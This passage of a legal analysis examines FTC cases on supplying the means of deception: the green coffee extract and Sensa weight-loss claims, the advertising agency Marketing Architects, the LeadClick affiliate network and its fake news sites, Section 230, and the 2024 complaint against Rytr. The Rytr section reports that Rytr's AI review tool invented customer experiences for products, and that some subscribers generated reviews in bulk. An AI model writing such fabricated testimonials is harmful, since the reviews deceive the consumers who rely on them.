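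The claim reached a much larger audience on April 26, 2012, when Mehmet Oz told viewers of *The Dr. Oz Show* about a "staggering" new study in which people lost 17 pounds in 22 weeks by doing nothing extra. His guest, Lindsey Duncan, added the figures for body weight and body fat. When Duncan and his companies settled with the FTC for $9 million in 2015, the agency alleged that he had begun selling green coffee extract shortly after agreeing to appear. Applied Food Sciences had no part in the broadcast, but it publicized the show in a press release in May 2012.

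The sellers of the supplement Pure Green Coffee started their business within weeks of the broadcast. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) quotes one of their advertisements: "I lost 17 lbs and reduced body fat by 16% in 22 weeks". Their websites showed footage from the program and cited the 10.5% loss of body weight. They sold more than 536,000 bottles, charging $48 for a single bottle. In November 2016 a federal judge entered a $30 million judgment against Nicholas Congleton, whom the FTC described as the pitchman behind the operation.

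This claim is easier to trace than the pictures of overtaking cars in the Shell case, because two sellers would be very unlikely to independently come up with the same figures of 17 pounds, 10.5% and 16%.

The sellers also exaggerated the claim. Duncan told viewers that subjects had taken the pills for only 12 weeks, and Pure Green Coffee advertised an average loss of 17 pounds in 12 weeks. Subjects took the extract for 12 weeks in total, but according to the article they lost only 7.9 pounds in that time. Pure Green Coffee also promised a loss of 20 pounds in four weeks, which has no basis in the study. The FTC's means-and-instrumentalities charge covered the material Applied Food Sciences gave its trade customers, so it did not make the company liable for these additions or for the television program.

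### The charges and the company's knowledge

The FTC brought three counts. The first two concerned the company's own claims that the extract caused substantial weight loss and that a clinical study proved it. In the third, the FTC alleged that the company had given trade customers "the means and instrumentalities for the commission of deceptive acts and practices" by supplying them with advertising and supposed substantiation that contained false claims. It charged this as a violation of both Section 5 and Section 12.

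The third count does not allege anything about what the company knew. But Jessica Rich, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the agency's press release that the company "knew or should have known that this botched study didn't prove anything".

The facts in the complaint support her. Applied Food Sciences had approved the trial plan, so it had reason to know about the workouts. Its February 2011 report showed nearly twice as much weight loss on the extract as the published article did. It had also received conflicting data sets from Nagendran. A reasonable company would have checked the raw data before basing a sales campaign on the results.

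Rich was talking about knowledge that a statement was false, whereas the 2025 Rytr order requires knowledge of a customer's plans when the product is lawful. The FTC did not need to prove that Applied Food Sciences knew its customers' plans, because the company had given them a weight-loss claim to help sell a weight-loss ingredient and could expect them to repeat it.

### The settlement and the retraction

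The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2014) required Applied Food Sciences to pay $3.5 million within a week. A judge signed it two days after the date on the complaint. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b), and since *AMG* it can no longer win such a payment in a contested case of this kind.

For any future weight-loss claim, the company must have at least two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials. Different researchers must conduct the trials independently, and the underlying data must be available to the FTC. This requirement is stricter than the standard the appeals court accepted in *POM Wonderful* the following year.

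A separate section prohibits the company from providing others with the means and instrumentalities to make false or misleading statements about its products. The order defines these means as "any information" for trade customers to use in their business, including advertising and purported substantiation. The company could keep selling the extract, but not with false material. The prohibition applies whether or not the company knows that the material is false. The order against Regina was more lenient because it included a knowledge condition.

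The company also had to give the FTC a list of everyone who had bought the extract since January 2012 and of potential buyers who had received the weight-loss material. It had to send each of them a letter about the lawsuit, stating that it would stop claiming the extract caused weight loss until it had scientific proof, and that it had given the FTC its customers' names. The letter did not ask recipients to stop making the claim themselves, although mentioning the list was a fairly clear warning.

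Vinson and Burnham retracted the article on October 16, 2014, five weeks after the settlement and more than two years after the broadcast. In their one-sentence retraction, *Randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, linear dose, crossover study* (2014), they explained that the sponsors "cannot assure the validity of the data". Nagendran did not join the retraction.

### Sensa's creator and Nutrition 21

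Eight months before it sued Applied Food Sciences, the FTC brought a similar charge against Alan Hirsch, a Chicago doctor. Hirsch created Sensa, a powder that people sprinkled on food to lose weight. He licensed it to the companies that sold it and owned 10% of one of them. Sensa sales between 2008 and 2012 came to nearly $364 million.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) in the Sensa case contains a means-and-instrumentalities count against Hirsch alone. The count alleges that he supplied the sellers with studies, endorsements and promotional materials that they used to deceive consumers. In a scientific abstract and four patent applications, Hirsch had reported that people in his first study lost an average of 5.6 pounds in six months. The promotional material gave the figure as 33.6 pounds, which is six times as much and is what one would get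 by mistaking the six-month total for a monthly average.

As a supplier, Hirsch was closer to the marketing than Applied Food Sciences was. He appeared in Sensa's infomercial and wrote a book promoting it, so the FTC could also charge him over his own statements to consumers. The FTC suspended $20 million of the $46.5 million judgment in the case because the company could not pay, according to HeraldNet's *Feds crack down on 4 bogus weight loss aids*. The FTC later pursued an advertising agency that wrote advertisements for Sensa.

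The FTC had dealt with a false claim from an ingredient supplier in 1997 without using the doctrine. Nutrition 21, a San Diego company, held the exclusive license to make and sell chromium picolinate, a form of the mineral chromium used in supplements. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1999) records that the company advertised the ingredient as reducing body fat, building muscle and lowering cholesterol. The FTC also read the advertisements as claiming that chromium picolinate was effective in treating and preventing diabetes.

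The FTC charged Nutrition 21 only with making false and unsubstantiated claims of its own. That was enough because the company advertised directly to consumers and even told them how much to take each day. The consent order required no payment, but it did require a stronger notice to customers than the one in 2014. Nutrition 21 had to send a letter asking businesses that resold the ingredient to stop using the challenged claims unless they had adequate evidence, and to pass the request on to their own customers. For three years it also had to send the letter to new customers.

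The FTC could therefore have stopped much of what Applied Food Sciences did by challenging the company's own claims, as it had with Nutrition 21. The additional count brought consumer harm into the case against a company that sold only to other businesses, and it matched the order's explicit ban on supplying false marketing material.

These were easy cases for the FTC because the suppliers had written or commissioned the false claims and profited when sellers repeated them. The suppliers had settled the wording before any seller used it, so the FTC could compare it with their evidence without investigating what they knew about each customer. A copywriter who drafts claims at a client's request may not have the evidence or a share in the sales.

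## Marketing Architects: an agency that wrote weight-loss advertisements

Marketing Architects, a Minneapolis advertising agency, wrote weight-loss claims for its clients' products. In February 2018 the FTC and the State of Maine sued the agency and filed a settlement with it on the same day. Its work is the closest human equivalent of AI copywriting in the FTC's health cases, because it wrote copy for products that clients supplied. But the agency also aired the advertisements and took customers' orders.

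The main client was Direct Alternatives, a supplement company in Maine that hired the agency in January 2006. Over the next nine years the agency created and aired radio advertisements for six of the company's weight-loss products. Listeners who called the toll-free number reached an automated ordering system, which the agency also scripted and ran. The FTC and Maine had already settled with Direct Alternatives in 2016. The settlement included a judgment of $16.4 million, the net sales of two of the products, AF Plus and Final Trim, over about three years. The court suspended most of the judgment because the company could not pay.

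### The advertisements

AF Plus was a capsule of açaí, green tea, ginseng and other plant extracts. The FTC quotes a radio advertisement that began, "Do you want to lose 10 pounds? How about thirty, or even fifty pounds?" The advertisement called the capsule a "proven breakthrough in weight loss". The agency had no studies of AF Plus and knew of none. People who called to order heard that they could keep eating their favorite foods, and that after 30 days they should be on their way to being 30 pounds thinner. Final Trim had largely different ingredients, but its callers heard almost the same promises.

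The agency also invented satisfied customers. "Stacey Howard" had supposedly lost "a ton of weight" with AF Plus, and "Jill Moore" was described as tired of being fat until she took Final Trim. An advertisement for PH Plus featured four fictitious women, three of whom were said to have lost ten pounds each.

The agency presented one radio advertisement as a health news report, another as a public service announcement about obesity and a third as an interruption of the scheduled program. An advertisement for Final Trim told listeners that it was "not a radio commercial" but a gift to anyone who needed to lose weight.

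From March 2009 to May 2011, the agency did similar work for Sensa, the powder created by Alan Hirsch. Its advertisements called Sensa "a clinically proven way to lose thirty pounds or more" and, after a warning attributed to the Surgeon General, invited listeners to join an "official free trial." According to the FTC, the agency reused themes that had drawn a strong response. Clients bought more advertising when their advertisements succeeded, so the agency had a financial interest in how well its claims sold the products.

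### The charges

The FTC brought five counts:

- The agency made false or unsubstantiated weight-loss claims for AF Plus and Final Trim.
- It falsely claimed that both products were proven to cause substantial weight loss.
- It presented fictitious people as real users of six products.
- It disguised advertisements for five products, including Sensa, as news reports or public service announcements.
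- It did not adequately tell callers that accepting a "free" or "risk-free" trial would enroll them in a plan of continuing shipments and charges.

The FTC brought the first four counts under Sections 5 and 12 and the last under Section 5 alone. Maine repeated all five under its own consumer protection law and also alleged that the agency had acted intentionally, which is a condition for civil penalties in that state.

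All five FTC counts accused the agency of its own deception, not of supplying the means for its client's. Four years earlier, the FTC had used means-and-instrumentalities liability against Applied Food Sciences and Hirsch because their material reached consumers through sellers. It did not need the doctrine here because consumers heard the agency's words in advertisements the agency aired and on a telephone system it controlled.

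The case therefore supports holding a copywriter directly liable for claims written for a client, at least when the copywriter also delivers them to the public. It gives much less support for holding a writer liable for only handing over a draft. The agency settled, so no court ruled on the charges.

### What the agency knew

The FTC did not include knowledge in any of its five counts, but it devoted a separate part of the complaint to four events:

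- In January 2006, Direct Alternatives forwarded its lawyer's advice to the agency's account manager. The lawyer had "serious questions" about whether the company could substantiate claims the agency had written for a product called Puranol. One was that the average American carries up to ten pounds of compacted waste. The lawyer warned that regulators would expect competent and reliable scientific evidence.
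- In December 2008, the client forwarded more legal advice. Its lawyers considered a reference to losing at least ten pounds "risky" without evidence that typical users did so. They strongly recommended deleting the phrases "burn fat" and "lose inches".
- In April 2011, a radio station refused to run advertisements for Acai Fresh, another of the client's products, until the agency provided substantiation. The account manager noted in the agency's database that the advertising team had none.
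- In January 2014, the agency's chief financial officer signed an acknowledgment that it had received the FTC's order against Sensa. That order prohibited weight-loss claims without at least two well-controlled human studies.

In the FTC's account, none of these warnings mentioned AF Plus or Final Trim. They were still strong evidence, because AF Plus had exactly the same formula as Acai Fresh, and the agency knew it had no substantiation for Acai Fresh. The telephone script for AF Plus also promised "fat burning power" and the loss of "pounds and inches", the kinds of claims the lawyers had wanted to remove.

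The Sensa order is more damaging evidence about the agency's later work than about the Sensa advertisements, which the agency had stopped airing almost three years before. About six months after signing the acknowledgment, the agency began advertising Neu Garcinia Cambogia for a different client. Its telephone script suggested that two weeks of use would put callers on their way to losing 30 pounds.

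For the testimonials, the FTC hardly needed documents. The agency knew that the customers were fictitious because it had invented them.

### The test for advertising agencies

Under the usual test, an advertising agency is liable if it actively participated in the deception and knew, or had reason to know, that the advertising was false or deceptive. Federal appeals courts developed the test in the 1960s, beginning with a case about shaving cream commercials.

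In *Carter Products* (1963), the Fifth Circuit considered a commercial for a shaving cream called Rise. To show that competing lathers dried out, the filmmakers had used a specially made foam that was not shaving cream. The advertising agency's chairman said he had not known about the foam. The court still accepted that an FTC order could cover the agency, which had come up with the idea of promoting Rise for its wetness, written the storyboards and hired the film producer. The deciding factor was how far the agency had "actually participated in the deception".

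In the opinion, published on Justia, the judges also distinguished advertising agencies from the suppliers in the means-and-instrumentalities cases. They cited two decisions against manufacturers that had supplied sellers with devices for unfair competition, and considered agencies different because they carry out their clients' wishes. On this view, agency liability and supplier liability are separate legal theories, and the FTC would have to decide which one fits a company that writes text on request.

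The knowledge requirement comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Doherty, Clifford, Steers & Shenfield, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1968). The agency had created television commercials for Sucrets, Merck's throat lozenge. The commercials showed flames in a person's throat going out as the lozenge went down, while an announcer said that Sucrets "kill even Staph and Strep germs". The lozenges could kill some germs on contact but could not cure a throat infection. The court held that, to be liable, an agency must know or have reason to know that the advertising is false, and found that this one did. The agency could have learned that the advertising was false by reading the package, which recommended the product for minor sore throats and told people with persistent symptoms to see a doctor.

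The FTC may not always have to prove knowledge. The First Circuit's *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963) concerned another shaving-cream commercial, in which an agency used plexiglass to imitate sandpaper. The agency objected that the FTC's order made it prove its own ignorance as a defense. The judges replied that the FTC had given it "an escape", and that agencies should bear at least "prima facie responsibility for conduct in which they participate". Maine is in the First Circuit, so this view would have carried weight if Marketing Architects had gone to trial. However, the judges were discussing the terms of an order, not the elements of a violation. The U.S. Supreme Court later took a stricter view of imitations in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, holding that an undisclosed mock-up in a supposed test is deceptive.

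The Seventh Circuit challenged the knowledge requirement more directly in *Porter & Dietsch, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), a case about diet tablets called X-11. A drugstore chain had published the manufacturer's advertisements under its own name, apparently without knowing that they were false. The court held the chain liable anyway because Section 12 prohibits disseminating a false advertisement and does not mention the advertiser's state of mind. The judges noted that the agencies in earlier cases had known the advertisements were false, so no court had needed to decide whether an agency that did not know could be liable.

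This reasoning would help the FTC most against an agency that places advertisements itself. The court did treat knowledge as relevant to the remedy. It limited the drugstore chain's order to the manufacturer's products but left the advertising agency, which had knowingly taken part, under an order covering all diet remedies.

### How far an agency may rely on its client

An agency cannot blame its client for a deception the agency created. Merck had given its agency accurate information about Sucrets, and the agency had turned it into half-truths. The FTC rejected the agency's defense that Merck's legal and medical departments had approved the commercials. It reasoned, in a passage the Sixth Circuit quoted, that judging whether an advertisement will mislead the public is the agency's expertise.

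An agency has more room to rely on others for technical facts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Standard Oil Company of California v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), an independent laboratory had reviewed the tests behind commercials for a gasoline additive. One commercial showed a meter falling from 100, labeled "dirty", to 20, labeled "clean". The meter was genuine, but the hydrocarbons it measured had fallen by only 50%, and viewers could not tell what its scale meant. The court held that the agency should have noticed the exaggeration, since doing so took no engineering knowledge.

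The court also explained that an agency must take more care the more it participates in the advertising, which depends on its role in writing the text, designing the images, researching public attitudes and choosing the audience. Marketing Architects would have faced a high standard, since it wrote the telephone scripts and the advertisements, aired the advertisements and analyzed how well they performed.

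An agency cannot rely only on a client's assurance that a claim is true. In *ITT Continental Baking* (1973), a case about nutritional claims for food, the FTC held that agencies must independently check the information they use, because otherwise the law would reward ignorance. Agencies do not necessarily have to evaluate clinical research as a scientist would. According to a 2014 LexBlog article, the FTC has generally pursued agencies more for the claims they made than for the quality and quantity of the science behind them. But Manatt's *Ad Agency Pays FTC $2M in Record Deal* reports the FTC's position that an agency that produces advertising as Marketing Architects did must at least ask about the scientific basis for a health claim.

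The hardest case for the FTC would be an agency that asks for evidence, receives a plausible published study and describes it accurately. If the study later turns out to be worthless, as the green coffee trial did, the agency may have had no reason to know. Marketing Architects, by contrast, called products "proven" without having any study.

### The settlement

Marketing Architects agreed to pay $2 million, among the largest payments the FTC had obtained from an advertising agency, without admitting or denying the allegations. The agency told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* that it disagreed with the allegations but considered a settlement "the best path forward" (Norfleet, 2018, *Minneapolis marketing agency to pay $2 million to settle complaint*).

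The FTC's order restricts what the agency may write for future clients. For several kinds of claim, the agency has a defense if it made reasonable inquiries and can show that it neither knew of the problem nor had reason to know. The defense covers only client work in which the agency has no ownership interest in the product and no license to advertise it. For health claims, the agency must also receive no royalties or other payments from sales.

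| Type of claim | What the order requires | Reasonable-inquiry defense |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weight-loss claims, such as substantial loss regardless of diet | The agency may never make them | No |
| Other weight-loss claims, and claims that a weight-loss product treats or cures disease | Randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled human testing | Yes |
| Other health claims for weight-loss products | Competent and reliable scientific evidence | Yes |
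| Statements that a weight-loss product is clinically proven, or about a study's results | No misrepresentation | No |
| Testimonials for any product | No misrepresentation of users' results | Yes |
| Advertisements presented as news, government messages or study recruitment | No misrepresentation | No |
| Free or risk-free trial offers | Accurate and clear terms | Yes |

The agency can usually recognize the seven banned claims and a false news format without evidence from the client, which may explain why the order allows no defense for them. The FTC regards the seven claims as always false and has published them to help advertisers and media companies screen ads. For most other claims, the agency needs information that only the client may have, and the order counts it in the agency's favor if it asks.

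The order prohibits the agency from making many of these claims or "assisting others in making" them. It therefore covers drafts that a client publishes itself, even though the complaint concerned advertisements that the agency had aired. The agency must also keep a copy of every different advertisement it produces for supplements, foods and drugs in the ten years after the order.

### What an AI provider may lack

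An account manager at Marketing Architects received the lawyers' warnings and recorded that the agency had no substantiation. The FTC could attribute this knowledge to the company because its employees handled the client's instructions. A seller can give an AI system the same instructions, and even paste in a lawyer's warning, without any employee of the provider reading them. The agency cases do not address whether a company knows what only its software has processed.

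The agency also worked with Direct Alternatives for nine years, so a warning about one product gave it reason to question claims for the next. An AI provider may have customers for just as long, but it may not review their earlier requests or connect one product with another. Other sellers may use the system only once.

Marketing Architects aired its advertisements and could have withheld any of them, as the radio station did with those for Acai Fresh. A provider that only returns a draft does not decide whether the seller publishes it. The FTC would find it harder to show that such a provider had itself made a claim to consumers or disseminated an advertisement, so it would need means-and-instrumentalities liability more.

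## LeadClick: an advertising network and fake news sites for diet products

LeadClick Media ran an online advertising network. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held LeadClick directly liable for deception on web pages that promoted diet products, although it neither sold the products nor created the pages. The decision gives the FTC a way to hold a company between seller and consumer liable without using means-and-instrumentalities liability. The court also rejected LeadClick's defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

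### LeanSpa and its affiliates

LeanSpa sold supposed weight-loss and colon-cleanse products online. It offered a free trial and then deceptively enrolled customers in automatic billing. In September 2010 it hired LeadClick to advertise the products through outside marketers called affiliates.

LeanSpa owed LeadClick $35 to $45 for each person who came from an affiliate's page and signed up for the trial. LeadClick owed the affiliate 80 to 90 percent of that and kept the rest, so both earned more when more people signed up. By 2011 LeanSpa accounted for about 85 percent of sales in the division of eight to ten people that ran the network.

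Some affiliates promoted LeanSpa on fake news sites. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Federal Trade Commission v. LeanSpa, LLC* (2015), the ruling that LeadClick appealed, describes three typical pages. Each displayed the logos of real news organizations and a picture of a reporter, "Julie", who was investigating an açaí berry diet. The article expressed skepticism, followed her progress week by week and ended with an endorsement. Below it, comments that appeared to be from customers described how much weight they had lost. No reporter had tested the products, and the comments were fake.

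These sites supplied most of the network's traffic to LeanSpa. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate websites that had each sent LeanSpa at least 1,000 consumers, and all 24 were fake news sites.

### What LeadClick's staff saw and advised

LeadClick's staff knew what the affiliates were doing. One employee testified that "everyone was using 'em", and an account manager said he had seen untrue information on sites advertising LeanSpa. Another employee assured an affiliate, with a smiley face, that "News Style landers are totally fine" (a lander is the page consumers reach after clicking an ad).

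Employees also suggested changes to the pages. One told an affiliate that claiming a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks was "much more realistic" than claiming a larger one. Another had noticed more sign-ups from pages that did not mention açaí, and advised an affiliate to write about a special ingredient or secret formula instead.

The most damaging exchange came after a state took action against another network for false advertising. A LeadClick employee asked an affiliate to make sure his pages contained nothing wildly misleading. The affiliate replied that he was removing references to a "news site" and might remove the reporter's pictures too. The employee advised him to keep the picture and "just add advertorial", a word for an advertisement that looks like an article.

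LeadClick also bought banner space on genuine news sites and resold some of it to affiliates, so a reader who clicked a banner there could arrive at a fake news site.

### The money

LeadClick billed LeanSpa $22 million but collected only $11.9 million. The district court decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute, and ordered LeadClick to give up the full $11.9 million. LeadClick objected that it had kept none of this money because it had paid its affiliates, but the judge refused to deduct those payments.

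The appeals court upheld the judgment against LeadClick. It reversed a separate order requiring LeadClick's parent company, CoreLogic, to hand over $4.1 million, because that sum repaid money CoreLogic had advanced to LeadClick.

LeadClick had closed in September 2011, so the case was mainly about money. The FTC obtained a monetary award under Section 13(b), which has not allowed such awards since *AMG*.

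### Knowledge, with participation or control

On appeal, LeadClick did not dispute that its affiliates had deceived consumers. It argued that a company violates Section 5 only if it creates the deceptive content or the content is attributable to it. The Second Circuit disagreed. It held that a company is liable if it knows of the deception and does either of two things:

- It participates directly in the deceptive scheme.
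- It has authority to control the deceptive content but allows the deception to continue.

The court took this test from cases about when an individual, such as a company officer, is liable for the company's deception. The Eleventh Circuit had already considered applying it to a business in *IAB Marketing Associates* (2014), where telemarketers sold trade association memberships as equivalent to major medical insurance. That court did not decide whether the FTC had to meet such a demanding test, because the business would have been liable under it anyway.

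Employees' messages and testimony easily established LeadClick's knowledge. The court found that LeadClick's conduct as a whole amounted to direct participation, because the company had recruited, paid and managed affiliates with fake news sites, suggested edits and bought banner space for them.

LeadClick's authority to control the pages came largely from its power to decide who could join the network and what they could run. Its standard contract required affiliates to get their websites approved. LeadClick said that in practice affiliates had to submit a site only if LeadClick asked, but the district court considered the right to review enough. A company can therefore have authority over content that it rarely checks. As in *Waltham Watch*, an approval clause did not help a company that knew about the deception and let it continue.

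As in other deception cases, the FTC did not have to show intent. The court treated both LeadClick's participation and its failure to use its control as the company's own deceptive practices, so it did not have to decide whether Section 5 covers aiding and abetting, the question *Central Bank* had raised.

For this it relied on *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a Ninth Circuit case about software that produced documents at its users' request. Neovi's website let people create checks, which the company then delivered. Fraudsters used the site to draw checks on other people's accounts. The Ninth Circuit held Neovi liable for its own conduct because it had created and delivered checks without proper verification, even though it had reason to believe that a vast number were unauthorized.

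In *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticized this use of *Neovi*. *Neovi* was an unfairness case, whereas the FTC accused LeadClick only of deception, and Neovi had delivered the fraudulent checks itself. Goldman also called it "bizarre" to treat allowing someone else's misconduct as a direct violation. His objection is a good one when liability rests on control, since failing to stop a false statement is not ordinarily the same as making one. It is weaker when liability rests on participation, because LeadClick paid for banners that led readers to the fake pages.

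### A different route from means-and-instrumentalities liability

The FTC had also cited *Winsted*, *Regina* and the *Magui* art case on appeal. LeadClick Media (2015) answered in its reply brief that the companies in those cases had made the false statements themselves. The court reached its decision without relying on the three cases, and its test differs from theirs in what the company must do and know:

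| Theory | What the company does | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Means and instrumentalities: false material | Supplies a false label, price list or study that sellers pass on | Nothing about a particular customer's plans |
| Means and instrumentalities: lawful product, under the 2025 order | Supplies a product or service | That the customer will use it to violate Section 5, or facts that give it reason to know |
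| Advertising agency, under the usual test | Actively participates in the deception | That the advertising is false, or facts that give it reason to know |
| *LeadClick* | Participates directly, or has authority to control the deception and lets it continue | That the deception is happening |

A supplier can be liable under the first two theories after a single sale, even if it has no further influence over the customer. Under the *LeadClick* test, liability depends on whether the defendant has a continuing role in the scheme or power over it, so the test is a better fit for a network that manages its marketers than for a manufacturer that has no contact with the buyer after the sale.

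Ferguson nevertheless cites the decision to support a knowledge requirement for products with lawful uses. The comparison has some force because LeadClick chose its affiliates, paid them and could reject their pages, yet the court still asked whether LeadClick knew about the deception. It would be odd to require less knowledge from a company that only sells a tool with lawful uses.

But Ferguson goes further than the court when he writes that a company is liable for its affiliates' deception "only if" it has actual knowledge. The court said that meeting the test is sufficient for liability, but it did not say that this is the only way to become liable. The district court cited decisions that hold a business responsible for its agents' misrepresentations even when it tried to prevent them. Because LeadClick's staff had actual knowledge, the court did not need to decide whether reason to know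 would have been enough, and *Neovi* suggests that it might be.

The decision is also an awkward model for the FTC's 2025 standard. If courts applied the *LeadClick* test to suppliers of lawful products, the FTC would have to prove participation or control as well as knowledge.

### Section 230 and the Accusearch test

Congress enacted Section 230 after a New York court ruled that an online message board could be liable for users' defamatory posts because it had removed some other posts. The ruling discouraged websites from moderating content at all. Section 230 protects a company if it meets three conditions:

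- It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or search engine.
- The unlawful content comes from "another information content provider".
- The legal claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that content.

A company is a content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. Parties often dispute what counts as developing it. The Tenth Circuit gave an influential answer in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc.* (2009), in an opinion by Judge Hartz.

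Accusearch's website, Abika.com, sold records of other people's telephone calls. Customers placed orders, outside researchers obtained the records, and Accusearch passed them on. With a few exceptions, federal law prohibited telephone companies from disclosing the records without their customers' consent, so obtaining them almost always required breaking the law or committing fraud. The FTC charged Accusearch with an unfair practice. Accusearch replied that it had created nothing, because the information came from the telephone companies and the researchers.

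Hartz held that developing information includes making it available or usable, which Accusearch did when it exposed confidential records. He limited this broad definition by asking who is "responsible" for the development. For example, a highway's builder is not responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. Under his test, an online service is responsible for unlawful content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content", where "offensive" refers to the feature that makes the content unlawful.

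Accusearch failed this test because it solicited orders for confidential records and paid researchers to get them, knowing they used illegal methods. Hartz contrasted this with an earlier case in which America Online had published incorrect stock prices from a vendor. America Online had asked the vendor for stock prices but had not solicited the errors, and it had told the vendor to correct the errors.

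Judge Tymkovich agreed with the result, but for a different reason. He thought the FTC was challenging how Accusearch did business, not what it published, so Section 230 did not apply. He also worried that the majority's test would depend on a vague inquiry into a company's motives.

The Second Circuit applied both lines of reasoning to LeadClick. It found that LeadClick had helped to develop the deceptive pages by recruiting and paying affiliates, proposing edits and buying banners. It also held that the FTC's claim concerned LeadClick's own deceptive practices and did not treat it as the publisher of its affiliates' words. The court doubted, without deciding, that LeadClick provided an interactive computer service, since its server only tracked consumers on their way to LeanSpa's website. The courts in *Accusearch* and *LeadClick* did not consider whether text written by an AI model comes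 from "another" provider.

### The case for a neutral intermediary

LeadClick's best argument was that it had not encouraged the two statements the FTC challenged as false: that a reporter had tested the products independently, and that the comments came from real consumers. It pointed out that the FTC had conceded that affiliates created this content before LeadClick became involved. Under *Accusearch*, it argued, the FTC had to show that LeadClick had encouraged these particular falsehoods, not just that it had encouraged affiliates to advertise diet products. It also argued that the suggestions about product pairings and ingredients had nothing to do with the false statements.

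The company also argued that choosing material and proposing edits are ordinary publishing work protected by Section 230. It said it had forwarded an advertiser's guidelines requiring affiliates to label their pages as advertisements, and that anything more it had done was, at most, aiding and abetting. It added that the FTC could still sue the people who had made the false statements, and had already settled with several of them.

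The Second Circuit answered that LeadClick's role "far exceeded that of neutral assistance". It pointed to the advice about a more realistic weight loss and to the banners on real news sites, which made consumers more likely to believe the fake news sites. Some of the evidence it listed does little to rebut LeadClick's argument, because America Online had also selected and paid its supplier, and the weight-loss figure was not one of the two statements at issue.

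The banners are better evidence. The district court explained that a link from a genuine news organization gave consumers another reason to think the page was real journalism. The judge also found that the pages' format was itself a claim that a reporter was testing the products. An employee who approved "News Style" pages, or advised an affiliate to keep the reporter's picture, was therefore encouraging one of the falsehoods the FTC had challenged.

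Goldman objects that the court never defined "neutral assistance" and used the same facts both to establish liability and to deny immunity. This matters most for a company that knows about a deceptive page and could remove it, but has not edited, promoted or paid for it. Under the *LeadClick* test, that company is liable for letting the deception continue. Yet courts have long treated whether to remove someone else's content as a publisher's decision, and knowing that the content is unlawful does not by itself end Section 230 protection. LeadClick had done much more than leave the pages up, so the court did not have to choose between the two rules.

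## Rytr in 2024: the complaint against an AI review writer

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr LLC, a Delaware company, of supplying the means to deceive consumers. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could quickly produce any number of fake testimonials, like those Marketing Architects invented for its clients' weight-loss products and the comments LeadClick's affiliates made up for their fake news articles. Rytr did not sell the reviewed products or post the reviews.

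The case was one of five in Operation AI Comply, an FTC campaign against deceptive uses of AI. In the other four, the FTC accused companies of making false promises about their own services, including a "robot lawyer" and online stores that AI would supposedly make profitable. The commissioners approved those four cases unanimously but split 3–2 over Rytr, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. FTC chair Lina Khan said when announcing the campaign that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the law firm Kelley Drye thought the Rytr case was new because it sought to hold a company directly liable for what its customers might do with its product, not because it involved AI.

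### The review option

The FTC's *Complaint* describes a website, Rytr.me, that used generative AI to write 43 kinds of text, which Rytr called "use cases". They included emails, blogs, story plots, product descriptions and Google search ads. From April 2021, Rytr also offered an option called "Testimonial & Review".

To get a review, a user chose a language, a tone (such as "critical", "convincing", "worried" or "funny") and a level of creativity from "none" to "max". The user then filled in two short fields, a name and a review title, and asked for one, two or three versions. Rytr returned finished text that the user could copy and post elsewhere.

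Every Rytr plan gave access to all 43 kinds of text, including a free plan with a tighter limit on length. A subscriber could generate 100,000 characters for $9 a month, or an unlimited amount for $29. The company as a whole earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. The FTC did not estimate how much of that came from people who wanted reviews, and the prices can't be used to work it out because Rytr did not sell the review option separately.

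Rytr had already withdrawn the option when the FTC announced the case, according to Holyoak's dissent in the Federal Register (2024).

### Dog shampoo and other examples

In one of the FTC's examples, a user typed "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the review title. Rytr returned a review of four sentences. The user had supplied nothing except the type of product, so the model made up all of the following:

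| Words in the review | What the model invented |
|---|---|
| "As a dog owner" | The reviewer has a dog |
| "I am thrilled" | The reviewer has tried the shampoo and is very pleased with it |
| "smelling better than ever" | The dog's smell has improved |
| "the shedding has been reduced" | The dog loses less hair |
| "his coat is shinier than ever" | The dog is male, and his coat has improved |
| "very easy to use" | The reviewer had no trouble applying the shampoo |
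| "smells really nice" | The shampoo has a pleasant scent |
| "I recommend that everyone try this out" | The reviewer would recommend it to anyone |

Reduced shedding and a shinier coat are objective effects, so a seller who advertised them would need substantiation. But the review would mislead readers even if the shampoo had both effects, because readers would believe that a real customer had observed them. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, cited the FTC's guides on endorsements, which say a review must come from a genuine user and reflect that person's honest opinion or experience.

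The other examples are similar. Given only the name of a replica Gucci canvas bag, the model wrote that the bag held eight liters and had a "hard shell exterior", even though it was canvas. Its review of a roofing contractor praised the company for handling the insurance paperwork. For another roofing company, it invented a satisfied customer who was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for more than two years.

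None of the examples involved a health product. A review of turmeric capsules written the same way would probably mention less pain or easier movement, which would be a health claim the seller never typed.

The FTC attributed the examples to "a user", but Kelley Drye understood them to be tests by the agency's investigators. If that is right, the examples are evidence of what the tool could produce, and the only evidence of how subscribers used it is in Rytr's records.

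### How many reviews subscribers generated

According to the FTC, Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. These groups presumably overlap, but together with the totals for individual subscribers, they still imply at least 480,000 reviews.

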